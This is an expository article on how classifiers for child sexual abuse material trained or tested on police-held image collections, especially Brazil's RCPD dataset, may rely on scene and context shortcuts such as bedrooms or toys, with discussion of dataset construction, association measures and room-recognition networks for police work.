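# Scene and context shortcuts in classifiers for child sexual abuse material trained on police-held images

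## What a shortcut is, and why police-held image collections invite them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows a person under 18 in sexually explicit content. United States law forbids making, distributing, receiving or possessing it. *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet* (Bursztein, Bright and colleagues, 2019) counts 82 countries with similar laws. Police forces search for CSAM on the computers and drives they seize, and online platforms search for it in what their users upload. Neither can look at everything by hand. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of CSAM, received more than 55 million files of suspected CSAM in 2025, according to Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology. Software therefore does much of the sorting. Some of this software consists of image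 classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to mark an image as CSAM or not.

Developers either train these classifiers on police-held images or use such images for the final test. A classifier can score well on that test by detecting a child and sexual content, or by detecting things that accompany them in the collection, such as a bedroom, poor image quality or the traces of a particular camera. The two kinds of classifier may score the same on the collection but will make different mistakes on other images.

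### Matching known files and classifying new ones

The older technique, hash matching, computes a short code that identifies a file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that human reviewers have already confirmed as CSAM. Hashes do not reveal the picture, so organisations can share them far more freely than the images. *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCMEC shared nearly 10 million hashes with dozens of technology companies in 2024.

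A database of this kind has no entry for an image that nobody has reported yet. Bursztein's team, from Google, NCMEC and the nonprofit Thorn, estimated the size of this gap from the metadata of 23.4 million reports. Among the files with a recorded hash, 84% of images and 91% of videos appeared in only one report. These figures overstate how much material was new, because the team compared exact file hashes, so any altered copy counted as a different file. Hash matching works best on files that recur often, such as one image that appeared 491,200 times.

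*Statement* (2026), published in November by Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, recommends hash matching for a wider range of services and, for certain providers, technology that detects previously unidentified CSAM. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the duty to look for new material applies to large platforms and covers only what users share publicly. The duty would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

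A classifier has to determine from an image's pixels whether it shows a child and whether the content is sexual. People find both judgments hard. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which law enforcement experts disagreed widely about indecency and about age groups, especially for older adolescents. It also cites a 2013 study in which medical specialists in child and adolescent development mistook two out of three young-looking adult women for adolescents. Nudity is an unreliable sign of sexual content, since it appears in some innocent images and is absent from some sexual ones.

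Many research teams avoid training on illegal images. They train models on related tasks for which legal images exist, such as age estimation, nudity detection or scene recognition, and a police partner then tests the finished model on real CSAM. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call these proxy tasks in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. Models trained directly on CSAM tend to score higher. Caetano and colleagues cite 2018 work by Vitorino and others in which a widely used pornography detector reached 77.5% accuracy on CSAM data, while a model trained directly on such data reached up to 85.5%. The difference may come from better recognition of abuse, from other features the training images had in common, or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from accuracy alone.

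### Correlation, sufficiency and reliance

Machine-learning researchers call a cue a shortcut when a model depends on it even though it only accompanies what the model is meant to recognise. For example, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs sorted into classes. They split a classifier's score for each class into components and showed a person the training photographs that activated each component most. One component of the "hummingbird" score responded to bird feeders. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. The team then collected real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some even gave that label to bees on a feeder, although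 "bee" is also an ImageNet class. After a second person checked the first one's findings, the team kept 322 such features across 233 ImageNet classes.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from researchers at TU Darmstadt and partner institutes, defines shortcuts formally. Only some input features are relevant to a task as its designers intend it, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. Spurious correlations exist in the data, and a model has a shortcut only when it bases its decisions on one.

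The relevant features of CSAM are the two that define it, the person's age and the sexual content, and the room is not part of that definition. Three different claims about a cue such as a bedroom should be kept separate, because each requires its own evidence.

A cue is correlated with the label when it is more common under one label than the other, for example when P(bedroom | CSAM) differs from P(bedroom | not CSAM). If each image is marked for both the label and the cue, counting is enough to establish the correlation, without a CSAM classifier.

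A cue is sufficient if it alone predicts the label better than chance. To test this, a researcher gives a model only the cue, such as a list of the furniture, and scores its predictions on images it did not train on. Isolating the cue is hard. A scene-recognition network that receives the entire photograph also receives the people in it, so its success would not show that the room was sufficient. Sufficiency also comes in degrees. In ImageNet's training set, the hummingbird feeder appears only in hummingbird pictures, so labeling every picture with a feeder "hummingbird" would never be wrong there, but it would identify fewer than a third of the hummingbirds.

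A particular trained classifier relies on a cue if its output depends on that cue when the relevant features stay the same. Showing this requires an intervention or a well-matched comparison, such as the same kind of people and content in different rooms, or the cue with the class absent, as in the photographs of empty feeders. A classifier can ignore a cue that would be enough to predict the label, because the relevant features predict it as well or better. It can also use a cue that is too weak to predict the label alone, so that the room affects the output in doubtful cases. Counts and cue-only models are therefore reasons to suspect reliance, but they don't demonstrate it.

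Some theory supports this suspicion. Ordinary training rewards a model for getting the label right, whichever features it uses. The TU Darmstadt survey reports that models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. Specialists disagree about apparent age, which makes it a noisy feature, while a bed is comparatively easy to recognise.

Spurious correlations have two origins, and CSAM collections probably contain both kinds. The survey calls a correlation world-induced when it also holds outside the dataset, as waterbirds do spend more time near water. Coelho and colleagues note that CSAM seldom shows public places, so a link with indoor rooms is probably world-induced. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data was gathered, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. A link between CSAM and image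 quality or camera traces could arise this way if the two classes came from different sources.

Context can be legitimate evidence. Law enforcement experts say in interviews that the setting and the objects in it help them with ambiguous images, and a toy in the room may bear on whether the person shown is a child. Neuhaus and colleagues accept this in general, since context makes people more confident too, and call a feature "harmful" only if it triggers the class on its own. That distinction is sensible for CSAM as well. An investigator may benefit when the room slightly raises the score of an already suspicious image, but a classifier that flags an image because of the room alone is faulty.

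### How police collections come about

A seized-image corpus is a by-product of investigations. In *Human-Centric Perception for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers often give a positive label to every image on a seized hard drive or in the files attached to an investigation report. Officers judge a picture using data from the investigation and other pictures from the same device. An image may therefore carry a positive label for reasons entirely outside its frame.

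Offenders also download ordinary pictures of children that families have posted on social media. These pictures don't meet a visual definition of CSAM, but if one label is applied to a whole drive, training pushes the classifier to call them positive. It can then learn only from incidental features. Some police collections avoid this by labelling each image separately. The Region-based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD), which the Brazilian Federal Police hold, derives its CSAM label from annotations of age and nudity. That rule is narrower than the law, but other people can check what the label means.

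Negatives, the images that are not CSAM, raise a separate difficulty. Caetano and colleagues list the known datasets of real CSAM. The table below gives those for which they report both a total and a number of CSAM images in comparable form.

| Dataset | Year | Images | CSAM images | CSAM share | What the rest contains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ULS-A | 2011 | 36,198 | 20,000 | 55% | Adult pornography, general images |
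| SCH-A | 2014 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | Adult content, general images |
| VTR-A | 2018 | 58,974 | 33,723 | 57% | Other images on the same seized disk |
| RCPD | 2018 | 2,138 | 836 | 39% | Adult pornography, non-sensitive images |
| Test-Set-CSA | 2021 | 2,200,379 | 5,000 | 0.2% | Pornography, juveniles, general images |
| ORO-A | 2024 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 25% | Pornography, people, other |

For ULS-A, Ulges and Stahl took the CSAM from a police partner and crawled the other images from public websites. Several later teams followed a similar protocol. This let them test CSAM against adult pornography, which proved the hardest category to tell apart from it. But because the positives and negatives were collected differently, any trace of how an image was collected predicts its label.

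The choice of negatives also determines which shortcuts help a classifier. If the negatives are street scenes and landscapes, it can rule out many of them just by checking for a person indoors. This helps much less with hard negatives, which are legal images that share much with CSAM, such as adult pornography or a family photograph of a child at home. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials (CSAM)* (Gutfeter et al., 2024) used a collection from the Polish hotline Dyżurnet in which most negatives contain nudity or soft erotica. The team used the coarsely labelled part of the collection for pretraining and evaluated only on the fully annotated images. Such care is uncommon. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets* (Macedo, Laranjeira et al., 2025) reviewed the field's data and found that researchers prioritize algorithmic performance and neglect diversity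 and documentation, which risks building in biases that appear only in use.

Outside researchers can check little for themselves because they are not allowed to see the images. With RCPD, they submit code or a finished model, authorised police staff run it on police servers, and the researchers receive only the results. For their 2022 analysis of RCPD, Laranjeira and colleagues received only aggregated statistics, while a federal police officer spot-checked random images to confirm that the automatic measurements matched them. For the study of NCMEC's reports, the researchers similarly wrote their measurements from a description of the data fields, and NCMEC's staff vetted and ran them.

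Access to these images is restricted for good reasons. They are illegal to possess, each viewing harms the victims again, and a trained model can leak its training data. Coelho and colleagues report that the British government forbids training on its Child Abuse Image Database even when police handle the images. But these restrictions keep researchers from doing the kind of inspection that exposed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues needed only about 45 seconds per ImageNet class because a person could look at the training pictures and notice what they had in common. With a police corpus, researchers have to guess the shortcut in advance, write a test for it and ask an officer to run it. Most of these corpora have also been used in only one study, so a second team rarely gets to test a different guess.

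### Reading the scores

Recall is the share of CSAM images that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of other images that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 of them CSAM. A classifier flags 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It leaves 630 of the other 900 unflagged, so its specificity is 70%, and the remaining 270 are false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, here 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is 72%. A program that never flags anything would have a plain accuracy of 90% on this set, because 900 of the images are not CSAM, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Because the CSAM share ranges from 0.2% to 57% in the table above, plain accuracies from different corpora are hardly comparable.

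Researchers in this field often put recall first, since a missed image may leave abuse unnoticed. Specificity matters more as CSAM makes up a smaller share of a collection. On a collection with the make-up of Test-Set-CSA, the same classifier would find 4,500 of the 5,000 CSAM images and raise about 659,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged image in a hundred would be CSAM.

None of these figures shows where the errors fall. Split the invented test set by setting, and the totals could hide this:

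| Images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| CSAM in a bedroom | 80 | 76 |
| CSAM in another setting | 20 | 14 |
| Other images, taken at home | 300 | 200 |
| Other images, taken elsewhere | 600 | 70 |

Recall is still 90% overall, but it is 95% in bedrooms and 70% outside them. Specificity is still 70% overall, but only 33% for pictures taken at home. A classifier that relies on the setting would make errors like these, flagging ordinary home photographs and missing CSAM whose surroundings differ from those in the training images. If the test set has few home photographs among its negatives, or little CSAM from unusual places, these errors barely lower the score.

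The same split could have another cause. Home photographs show children more often than street photographs do, and a classifier that mistakes non-sexual nudity for sexual content would also fail on home photographs, whatever the room. Coelho and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they applied a model trained on indoor scenes to police images. It recognised CSAM well on RCPD but did poorly on the other images there, and in a second police collection it often mistook ordinary pictures of people for CSAM or pornography. They suspect that non-sexual nudity caused the errors, but their test did not vary the room and the people separately.

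The evidence on missed images is so far more a warning from practice than a measurement. Police officers told Coelho and colleagues that the bedrooms in Places365, a public scene dataset common in this work, look like rooms from a magazine. The team expects models trained on them to do worse on bedrooms from other backgrounds and in poor light.

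## The Brazilian police dataset RCPD and what correlates with its labels

Research teams used to test their CSAM classifiers on whatever images their local police held, so nobody could tell which classifier was better. Macedo, Costa and dos Santos (2018), in *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection*, worked with the Brazilian Federal Police to create RCPD as a common test. The lead author's master's thesis, *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces* (Macedo Neto, 2019), describes the collection in more detail. In 2022 a team that included Macedo measured which rooms, objects and other image properties correlate with RCPD's CSAM label.

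RCPD is mainly a test set. A correlation in a test set can inflate a classifier's score, but it can't affect what the classifier learns. If bedrooms correlate with the CSAM label, a classifier that responds to bedrooms will score well on RCPD, wherever it learned to do so. If a team also trains on part of RCPD, the classifier can learn the cue from those images.

### How the label works

The police gathered the CSAM images and labelled them internally. RCPD has 5,111 boxes, of which 1,820 mark people, 1,719 mark faces and the rest mark intimate body parts. The labels also record each person's age, gender, ethnicity and level of nudity (none, seminude, nude or sex). The police seldom know who the people in such images are, so they estimate ages from appearance.

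Under the rule that turns these annotations into labels, an image is labelled CSAM if it shows at least one person who appears to be 13 or younger and contains nudity or sexual activity. The nudity need not be the child's, so an image of a clothed child beside a nude adult also counts.

This rule does not use the room, the lighting or the file format. RCPD is therefore better suited to looking for context cues than a collection in which officers judged each picture as a whole. Officers say that the setting helps them decide doubtful cases, so their labels would partly reflect it. Context could still affect RCPD's labels, because a toy in the picture could make an annotator estimate a lower age. Any other link between the room and the label must come from how the images were chosen.

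### What the CSAM images are compared with

RCPD contains 836 CSAM images, about 286 images of adult pornography, 508 other images of people and 508 images without people. Macedo Neto sorted the images of people by nudity level and by the age of the youngest person. The table below groups those counts into three age bands. The published totals differ by up to three images, so the CSAM cells add up to 835.

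| Youngest person in the image | None | Seminude | Nude | Sex | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 or younger | 187 | 215 | 662 | 173 | 1,237 |
| 15–20 | 22 | 46 | 100 | 8 | 176 |
| 25 or older | 14 | 27 | 150 | 26 | 217 |

The age bands come from Adience, a public dataset of faces that the team used to train its age estimator, and there are gaps between them. The band from 15 to 20 straddles the legal limit of 18, and it contains 108 of the images counted as adult pornography in RCPD. Some of these may legally be CSAM, but a classifier that flagged them would be scored as wrong.

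The 508 other images of people count as safe under the rule, but 215 of them show a child at the "seminude" level. Only 187 images in the collection, 14% of the negatives, show a child with no nudity, although family photographs of clothed children are among the most common pictures on an ordinary phone or computer. Another 39% of the negatives contain nobody, and a program can dismiss those just by finding no person in them.

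Adult pornography, the hardest category to tell apart from CSAM, makes up about a fifth of the negatives. About three in four images containing nudity or sexual activity are CSAM, so a program that detected only nudity would do fairly well. This matters when interpreting the results of the seven-model system that Ernesto (2026) tested on RCPD.

The origin of the negatives is less clear than the CSAM's. Macedo Neto writes that the collection's files came from real cases, and elsewhere that the team mixed the CSAM with groups of unrelated images. If many negatives came from outside police casework, traces of how each image was collected could predict its label.

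### The 2018 benchmark

The first program that the team measured on RCPD was its own. It works in three steps:

1. OpenNSFW, a network that Yahoo released for recognising pornography, gives the whole image a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.3, the program stops and reports no CSAM.
2. Otherwise, a face detector finds the faces, cuts them out and aligns them.
3. An age estimator examines each face. If it judges any of them to be a child's, the program reports CSAM.

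The team compared this with two tools the Federal Police already used. NuDetective looks for skin colours, and LED searches for files the police already know. The specificities in the table are calculated from the recall and precision that Macedo Neto published. Precision is the share of flagged images that are CSAM.

| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NuDetective | 57.4% | 82.5% | 41% |
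| LED | 76.5% | 59.2% | 88% |
| 2018 detector | 79.8% | 63.6% | 90% |

NuDetective flagged 155 of the 508 images that contain no people. It uses skin colour as a cue, which a programmer chose by hand, and many things other than skin have that colour. The collection includes these 508 images to expose such false alarms.

LED's published rates imply that it flagged about 162 of the 1,302 images that RCPD labels as non-CSAM. LED recognises known evidence, so these images had probably passed through an earlier police case. This is reassuring because it suggests that at least some of the negatives share their origin with the CSAM images, but 162 images are too few to show that the negatives as a whole do.

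The team trained none of the 2018 detector's parts on CSAM, so the detector could not have learned the peculiarities of police-held images. Its age estimator receives only a cropped face, so the room can't affect the age estimate. OpenNSFW, however, receives the whole photograph. Yahoo trained it on a private collection, and if bedrooms were common in the pornographic part of that collection, the network may respond to them. The benchmark measured only whether the final answers were correct, so it can't show whether bedrooms influence OpenNSFW.

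The step that looks for a child probably caused most of the missed images. The pornography step found 95% of the images with nudity or sexual activity, while the face and age steps together found only 72% of the images with children. The project page *csam classification* reports that a detection application for the public prosecutors of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais built on this method.

### How the 2022 profile described images that nobody could see

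Laranjeira and colleagues wanted to describe RCPD to other researchers without showing them anything from it. They chose a set of automatic measurements, which they call signals. Most came from networks that other teams had trained on legal pictures.

| Signal | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | YOLOv4, an object detector | 80 kinds of object, such as "bed" or "teddy bear" |
| Scene | A network trained on the public dataset Places365 | One of 365 places, grouped into broader classes such as indoor and outdoor |
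| Pornography | OpenNSFW and a second detector, Porn-JS | A probability, or one of five categories |
| People | A face detector, an age and gender estimator, and a skin-tone formula | Number of faces, apparent age and gender, skin tone |
| Luminance | Calculation from the pixels | Average brightness |
| Image quality | BRISQUE, a quality estimate that needs no undamaged original for comparison | A single score |
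| File data | The file itself | File type, colour mode, shape and resolution |

The choice of signals followed earlier work on CSAM. The scene and object detectors are there because police experts use the setting in doubtful cases. Brightness and quality are there because Yiallourou and others treated darker scenes as more suspicious when they built a synthetic dataset in a 2017 study. Nobody had checked that assumption about CSAM on real images.

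The team released only aggregates. It withheld what it calls dense features, the long lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, because someone might use them to generate new abusive imagery. A short label such as "indoor" doesn't carry that risk, especially once the police have counted it across many images. In 2026 Caetano and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the profile, followed it with a dataset that describes the structure of the images.

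RCPD suited this exercise because its human annotations can be used to check the automatic signals. The object detector's counts of people were close to the annotators'. It found no people in 521 images and exactly one person in 1,324, while the annotators' figures were 508 and 1,294. OpenNSFW flagged 98% of the images labelled "sex", 90% of those labelled "nude" and 5% of those without nudity, but also 67% of those labelled "seminude". The age estimator's results correctly showed that children between 8 and 13 dominate the collection, but overestimated the number of young adults.

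The annotators did not label rooms, furniture or toys, so the only evidence of whether a picture contains them is the output of a network trained on other kinds of photographs.

### The association measure

To find out which signals go with the CSAM label, the team used normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

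nPMI = ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] / (−ln P(y))

P(x, y) is the share of images that have both x and y, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that have x and y respectively. If x and y are unrelated, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the result is 0. The result is 1 if every image with x also has y, and negative if they occur together less often than expected by chance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection has 1,000 images, of which 400 are CSAM. A detector finds a teddy bear in 60 images, and 40 of those are CSAM. If teddy bears were unrelated to the label, we would expect 40% of the 60 images, or 24, to be CSAM. The actual number is 1.67 times as high, and ln 1.67 is 0.51. Let y be the CSAM label, so that P(y) is 0.4 and −ln P(y) is 0.92. The nPMI is 0.51 / 0.92, or 0.56.

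An association of this size may be of little use for prediction, because the association measure does not reflect how few CSAM images contain the object. A program that flagged every picture with a teddy bear would find 40 of the 400 CSAM images and raise 20 false alarms among the other 600. Its recall would be 10%, its specificity 97% and its balanced accuracy 53%, barely better than guessing.

The result also depends on which attribute is y. If y were the teddy bear, the same 60 images would give 0.18. Laranjeira and colleagues define x and y only as the two attributes compared, and their charts show associations as colours without values. A reader can see the direction of an association and roughly compare colours within one chart, but can't recover an exact strength.

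The measure comes from research on bias. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) examines which labels an image classifier tends to give together with "man" or "woman". It compares several measures on Open Images, a public dataset with nearly 20,000 labels. Mutual information without normalisation ranked rare labels highest, because a handful of images can produce an extreme ratio, while a plain difference in percentages ranked very common labels highest. Normalised mutual information brought out both rare and common labels.

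Aka and colleagues left open whether it works as well with few labels. RCPD is comparatively small. Even its most common scene label covers only about 160 images, so a few wrong detections can change the result for a rare object. The profile guards against this by colouring a cell only when the number of images differs from the expected number by more than a 95% confidence interval allows. With 20 scenes and 20 objects shown, one or two could still exceed that threshold by chance.

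### What goes with the CSAM label

The strongest correlations with the CSAM label follow from the labelling rule. Children under 14 and pornographic content are both much more common in the CSAM images than in the rest of the dataset. Laranjeira and colleagues treat this partly as a weakness of the collection and recommend balancing it with more ordinary pictures of children and more adult pornography. A classifier can do well on the current mix without often having to combine a judgment about whether an image shows a child with one about whether it is pornographic.

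The scene network classifies most of the images as indoor. Furniture is the most common group of objects after people, which also suggests indoor settings. Most types of residential room are positively associated with the CSAM label. "Teddy bear" is fairly common and strongly associated with the label.

Among the few RCPD images that show more than one person, those that are not CSAM usually show people of similar ages. This suggests that the dataset has few ordinary pictures of a parent with a child. A classifier could therefore treat any adult next to a child as a sign of CSAM with little effect on its test score.

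RCPD also has more than 170 images of children in which no child's face is visible. Laranjeira and colleagues mention them because age estimators need a face. By Macedo Neto's counts, 172 of 173 such images are CSAM, compared with 62% of the images where a child's face is visible. With the CSAM label as y, the nPMI of a hidden face is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Family albums contain many pictures of children from behind or at a distance, but RCPD has only one such image among its negatives. A classifier that flagged every image of a child with no visible face would therefore produce one false positive in the whole dataset. It would find only a fifth of the CSAM, so this cue could not explain a high score by itself, though it could add to one.

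Most of the people in RCPD are light-skinned. The profile counts 2,012 labelled people, somewhat more than the thesis does, and the annotators described 73% of them as white and 4% as black. By contrast, most victims in reports of sexual abuse to Brazil's human rights hotline are black and brown girls. Forensic experts told the team that most of the CSAM seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad, which may explain the difference.

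This skew differs from the association with teddy bears. The profile gives skin tone for the whole collection, without separating CSAM from the rest, so there is no evidence that skin tone predicts the label in RCPD. The risk is instead that a classifier could fail on dark-skinned children with little effect on its score.

### Brightness, image quality and file data

The profile does not report whether the CSAM label correlates with brightness, image quality or any of the file data. Its appendix has charts of all these signals, but each covers the entire collection without separating the CSAM images from the others. The charts show, for instance, that most files are JPEGs and how the quality scores are spread.

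The study therefore does not test whether CSAM is darker or of poorer quality than the other images. This is surprising because the team's software can split any chart by up to three attributes, and it did split the age charts this way. The police could make the comparison from measurements they have already taken.

### Rooms that a network mistook for ice

The scene labels contain gross errors. The second most common label in RCPD is "clean room", meaning a dust-free laboratory, and the third is "ice floe". Laranjeira and colleagues report that both are mistakes. The 20 most common labels also include "iceberg", "crevasse", "ice shelf" and "igloo", which are similarly implausible.

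One plausible reason is that the network must choose one of 365 places even when a person fills the frame and little of the room is visible. Its training photographs were also of a different kind from the images in RCPD. *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery* reports that a later test with Federal Police experts found a "notable discrepancy" between common scene datasets and actual abuse material.

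The effect of these errors depends on what caused them. If the network's labels were more or less random when the room wasn't visible, the true association between homes and CSAM would be stronger than the measured one. Errors labelled "ice floe" would also make the collection look less indoor than it is, because "ice floe" counts as outdoors. But if the network responded to the people in the image, an association with a scene could be an association with people. This is a concern for "nursery", the most common label, because a small child may be part of what makes a room look like a nursery.

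The finding that most of the images are indoors is more reliable than any finding about a single type of room. Two networks trained on different data support it, one through scenes and the other through furniture. It also agrees with the 2017 study by Yiallourou and others, which stated that CSAM occurs more often indoors.

### Whether the toy and the home point to abuse or to a child

Laranjeira and colleagues warn that the association with teddy bears could weaken if someone balanced RCPD for the presence of children. The invented collection from above shows why. Suppose that 600 of its 1,000 images show a child, including all 400 CSAM images, and that a teddy bear appears in one in ten CSAM images, one in ten ordinary images of children, and no others. There would then be 60 images with teddy bears, 40 of them CSAM, which gives the same nPMI of 0.56 as before. But once an investigator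 knows that an image shows a child, the teddy bear adds no information about whether it is CSAM.

Judging by RCPD's real counts, this effect could be large. CSAM makes up 39% of the whole collection but 68% of the pictures of children. An object that appears only near children, and equally often in abusive and ordinary pictures of them, would occur with the CSAM label 1.7 times as often as chance predicts. The published association is therefore about what one would expect if teddy bears were connected with abuse only through the presence of a child, but it is also consistent with a modest connection of their own.

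The association between residential rooms and CSAM raises a similar doubt. The team notes that nobody balanced the collection for context, and takes the association as a sign that residential cues could help the police decide which images to examine first. The lack of balancing is a fair reason to believe that CSAM often shows homes, but a weaker reason to believe that homes distinguish CSAM from other images, because that depends just as much on the negatives. Nearly four in ten of RCPD's negatives contain no people, and the published descriptions do not give their settings. If many of these images show landscapes or streets, homes will correlate with CSAM largely because images of homes are more likely to contain people.

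A suspect's computer holds a different mix of images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of CSAM shows a home. If 20% of the other images do, a home is four times as common in CSAM as elsewhere. If the same CSAM is on a family computer where 70% of the other images were taken at home, a home is only 1.14 times as common, and sorting by room would save an officer very little time.

A more careful comparison would control for the people in the images. The police could count teddy bears and bedrooms only among the 1,238 images that show a child, and compare the 836 that are CSAM with the 402 that are not. They could do the same among the images with nudity, comparing CSAM with adult pornography. The existing software could make both comparisons, but the profile reports neither. The results would still be rough, because there are only 402 non-CSAM images of children and more than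 half of them are in the "seminude" group.

Even a clear result would describe only the images, not how a classifier behaves. The profile includes networks that detect objects, scenes and pornography, but none that the team trained to recognise CSAM. A classifier tested on RCPD could ignore teddy bears, however strongly they are associated with the label.

Aka and colleagues designed the measure for a classifier's own predictions, and the police could use it that way here by substituting a classifier's predictions for the CSAM labels. If the classifier flagged residential scenes more often than the labels justify, that would be a reason to suspect that it relies on them. A comparison of matched images would still have to rule out the people in the images as the cause. Laranjeira and colleagues proposed an interactive tool that could accept such predictions from researchers who submit a classifier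 for testing. In 2022, the tool was awaiting approval from the police and a university ethics board.

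## Scene classifiers built on purpose for police work

Knowing which room a photograph shows may help police officers whether or not anyone has settled why homes correlate with CSAM in RCPD. Researchers working with the Brazilian Federal Police have therefore trained networks to recognise rooms, so that officers can use the setting when they sort a suspect's files. The police then ran these networks on real CSAM. Those tests measure how well the networks recognise rooms in such material and, less directly, whether recognising rooms helps to separate CSAM from other images.

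### How police staff use the setting

The case for these tools starts with how people judge doubtful images. For *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2017), Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues had five people sort images from one closed British case. Four were police employees and the fifth was a researcher who had worked in a national police unit. Pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of the images both members had seen, mainly because most of the images were plainly harmless. Of the images that at least one member of a pair judged illegal, both members judged only 30% to 60% illegal.

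The researchers then discussed 56 images with the four police employees. The coders had disagreed on 36 of them. When the employees couldn't tell a person's age from their appearance, they looked at the background. Toys, bedding and wallpaper suggested a child's room. A secluded place such as a hotel room suggested secrecy, while an open one such as a beach made an innocent explanation more likely. Pictures from a professional studio remained difficult to judge because they could have a legitimate purpose.

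None of the four did this work in their current jobs, so Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, repeated the exercise with five digital forensics analysts who classify such images every day. The analysts also used the surroundings, such as by comparing a person's size with a chair. Their lowest and highest age estimates for the same file typically differed by four to five years. They agreed almost perfectly on which of three legal severity categories each file belonged to. But every analyst placed all 99 files in one of those categories, so the set had no clearly innocent pictures. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that analysts would agree on whether an image is illegal at all, which is where the setting matters most.

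Both studies recorded what police staff say they look at. Neither hid the background to see whether the judgments changed, and neither compared the age estimates with known ages. The studies are good evidence that experts consider the setting relevant, but they don't show that it makes experts more accurate. The participants also counted some things outside the picture as context, such as a file name or the relationship between the photographer and the person shown, so a network that outputs "bedroom" supplies only a small part of what they meant.

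### Places8

*Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery*, by Pedro Valois and colleagues, describes Places8, a public dataset for training room classifiers without CSAM. The researchers merged the 159 indoor categories of Places365 into 62, then chose eight classes with officers of the Federal Police: bathroom, bedroom, child's room, classroom, dressing room, living room, studio and swimming pool. Places8 has 364,806 training images and 40,534 test images. Its public record contains only file names and labels, and users download the photographs from Places365.

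The child's room is a separate class because it matters in investigations. Many pictures of such a room on a drive may indicate that the drive holds pictures of children, even if none of them is explicit. Hotel rooms are in the "bedroom" class with dormitories and youth hostels, so a classifier trained on Places8 can't tell them apart from other bedrooms, although the British police employees found hotel rooms telling. The officers also asked for photographic studios, but Places365 has none, so television studios took their place.

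For the final test, officers labelled the settings of 615 images drawn at random from two police categories, CSAM and suspected CSAM. They labelled 392 as indoor and 118 as outdoor, and the other 105 showed too little of the surroundings to tell. Of the images with a recognisable setting, 77% were indoors. This is firmer evidence than RCPD's scene labels because people looked at the images.

The officers did not label ordinary images in the same way, so the count can't show whether indoor settings are more common in CSAM than in ordinary images. It does show that a filter keeping only indoor images would discard at least 19% of the CSAM in the count.

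### Two ways to learn a room

Self-supervised learning lets a network learn from unlabelled photographs. Valois and colleagues got their best results with a version called Barlow Twins. It makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers. Training pushes the two lists to match, so the network has to represent whatever survives the alterations. It also pushes the numbers within a list to carry different information. The team took a network already trained this way on ImageNet, continued the training on about 2.5 million indoor photographs, and then trained it with labels on Places8. It reached a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, of 71.6%. Random guessing among the eight classes would give 12.5%.

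Few-shot learning is meant for cases with few labelled examples. In *Transformers-Based Few-Shot Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2024), Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network to compare images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. For each class, the lists from a few labelled reference images are averaged into a prototype, and a new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. The researchers trained the network on thousands of small exercises of this kind, called episodes, using 268 scene classes that do not overlap with Places8. To apply it to new classes, an officer supplies five labelled images of each. This does not change the network's weights, so they retain nothing from the police images.

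The few-shot network scored 73.5% on Places8, but this is not comparable with the self-supervised network's 71.6% because the few-shot network's reference images came from the test set. When the team took the reference images from a separate part of Places8 and classified the whole test set, the few-shot network scored 69.25%. That is slightly lower than the self-supervised network's score, but the few-shot network used 40 labelled images of the eight rooms instead of 364,806.

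Valois and colleagues also collected 80 photographs from web searches and from Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from 63 countries, to test how well a network classifies less typical rooms. The self-supervised network scored 77.5% on these photographs, and the few-shot network later scored 65.4%.

### Rooms in police images

On the 392 indoor police images, the self-supervised network's balanced accuracy fell to 36.7%. Coelho and colleagues tested the few-shot network on 374 indoor police images, first with reference images from Places8 and then with references from the police collection. The table shows the percentage of images of each room type that the few-shot network recognised.

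| Room | Places8 images | Police images, Places8 references | Police images, police references |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bathroom | 89 | 80 | 91 |
| Bedroom | 68 | 48 | 47 |
| Child's room | 61 | 36 | 51 |
| Living room | 54 | 7 | 45 |
| Studio | 89 | 19 | 80 |
| Swimming pool | 79 | 71 | 68 |

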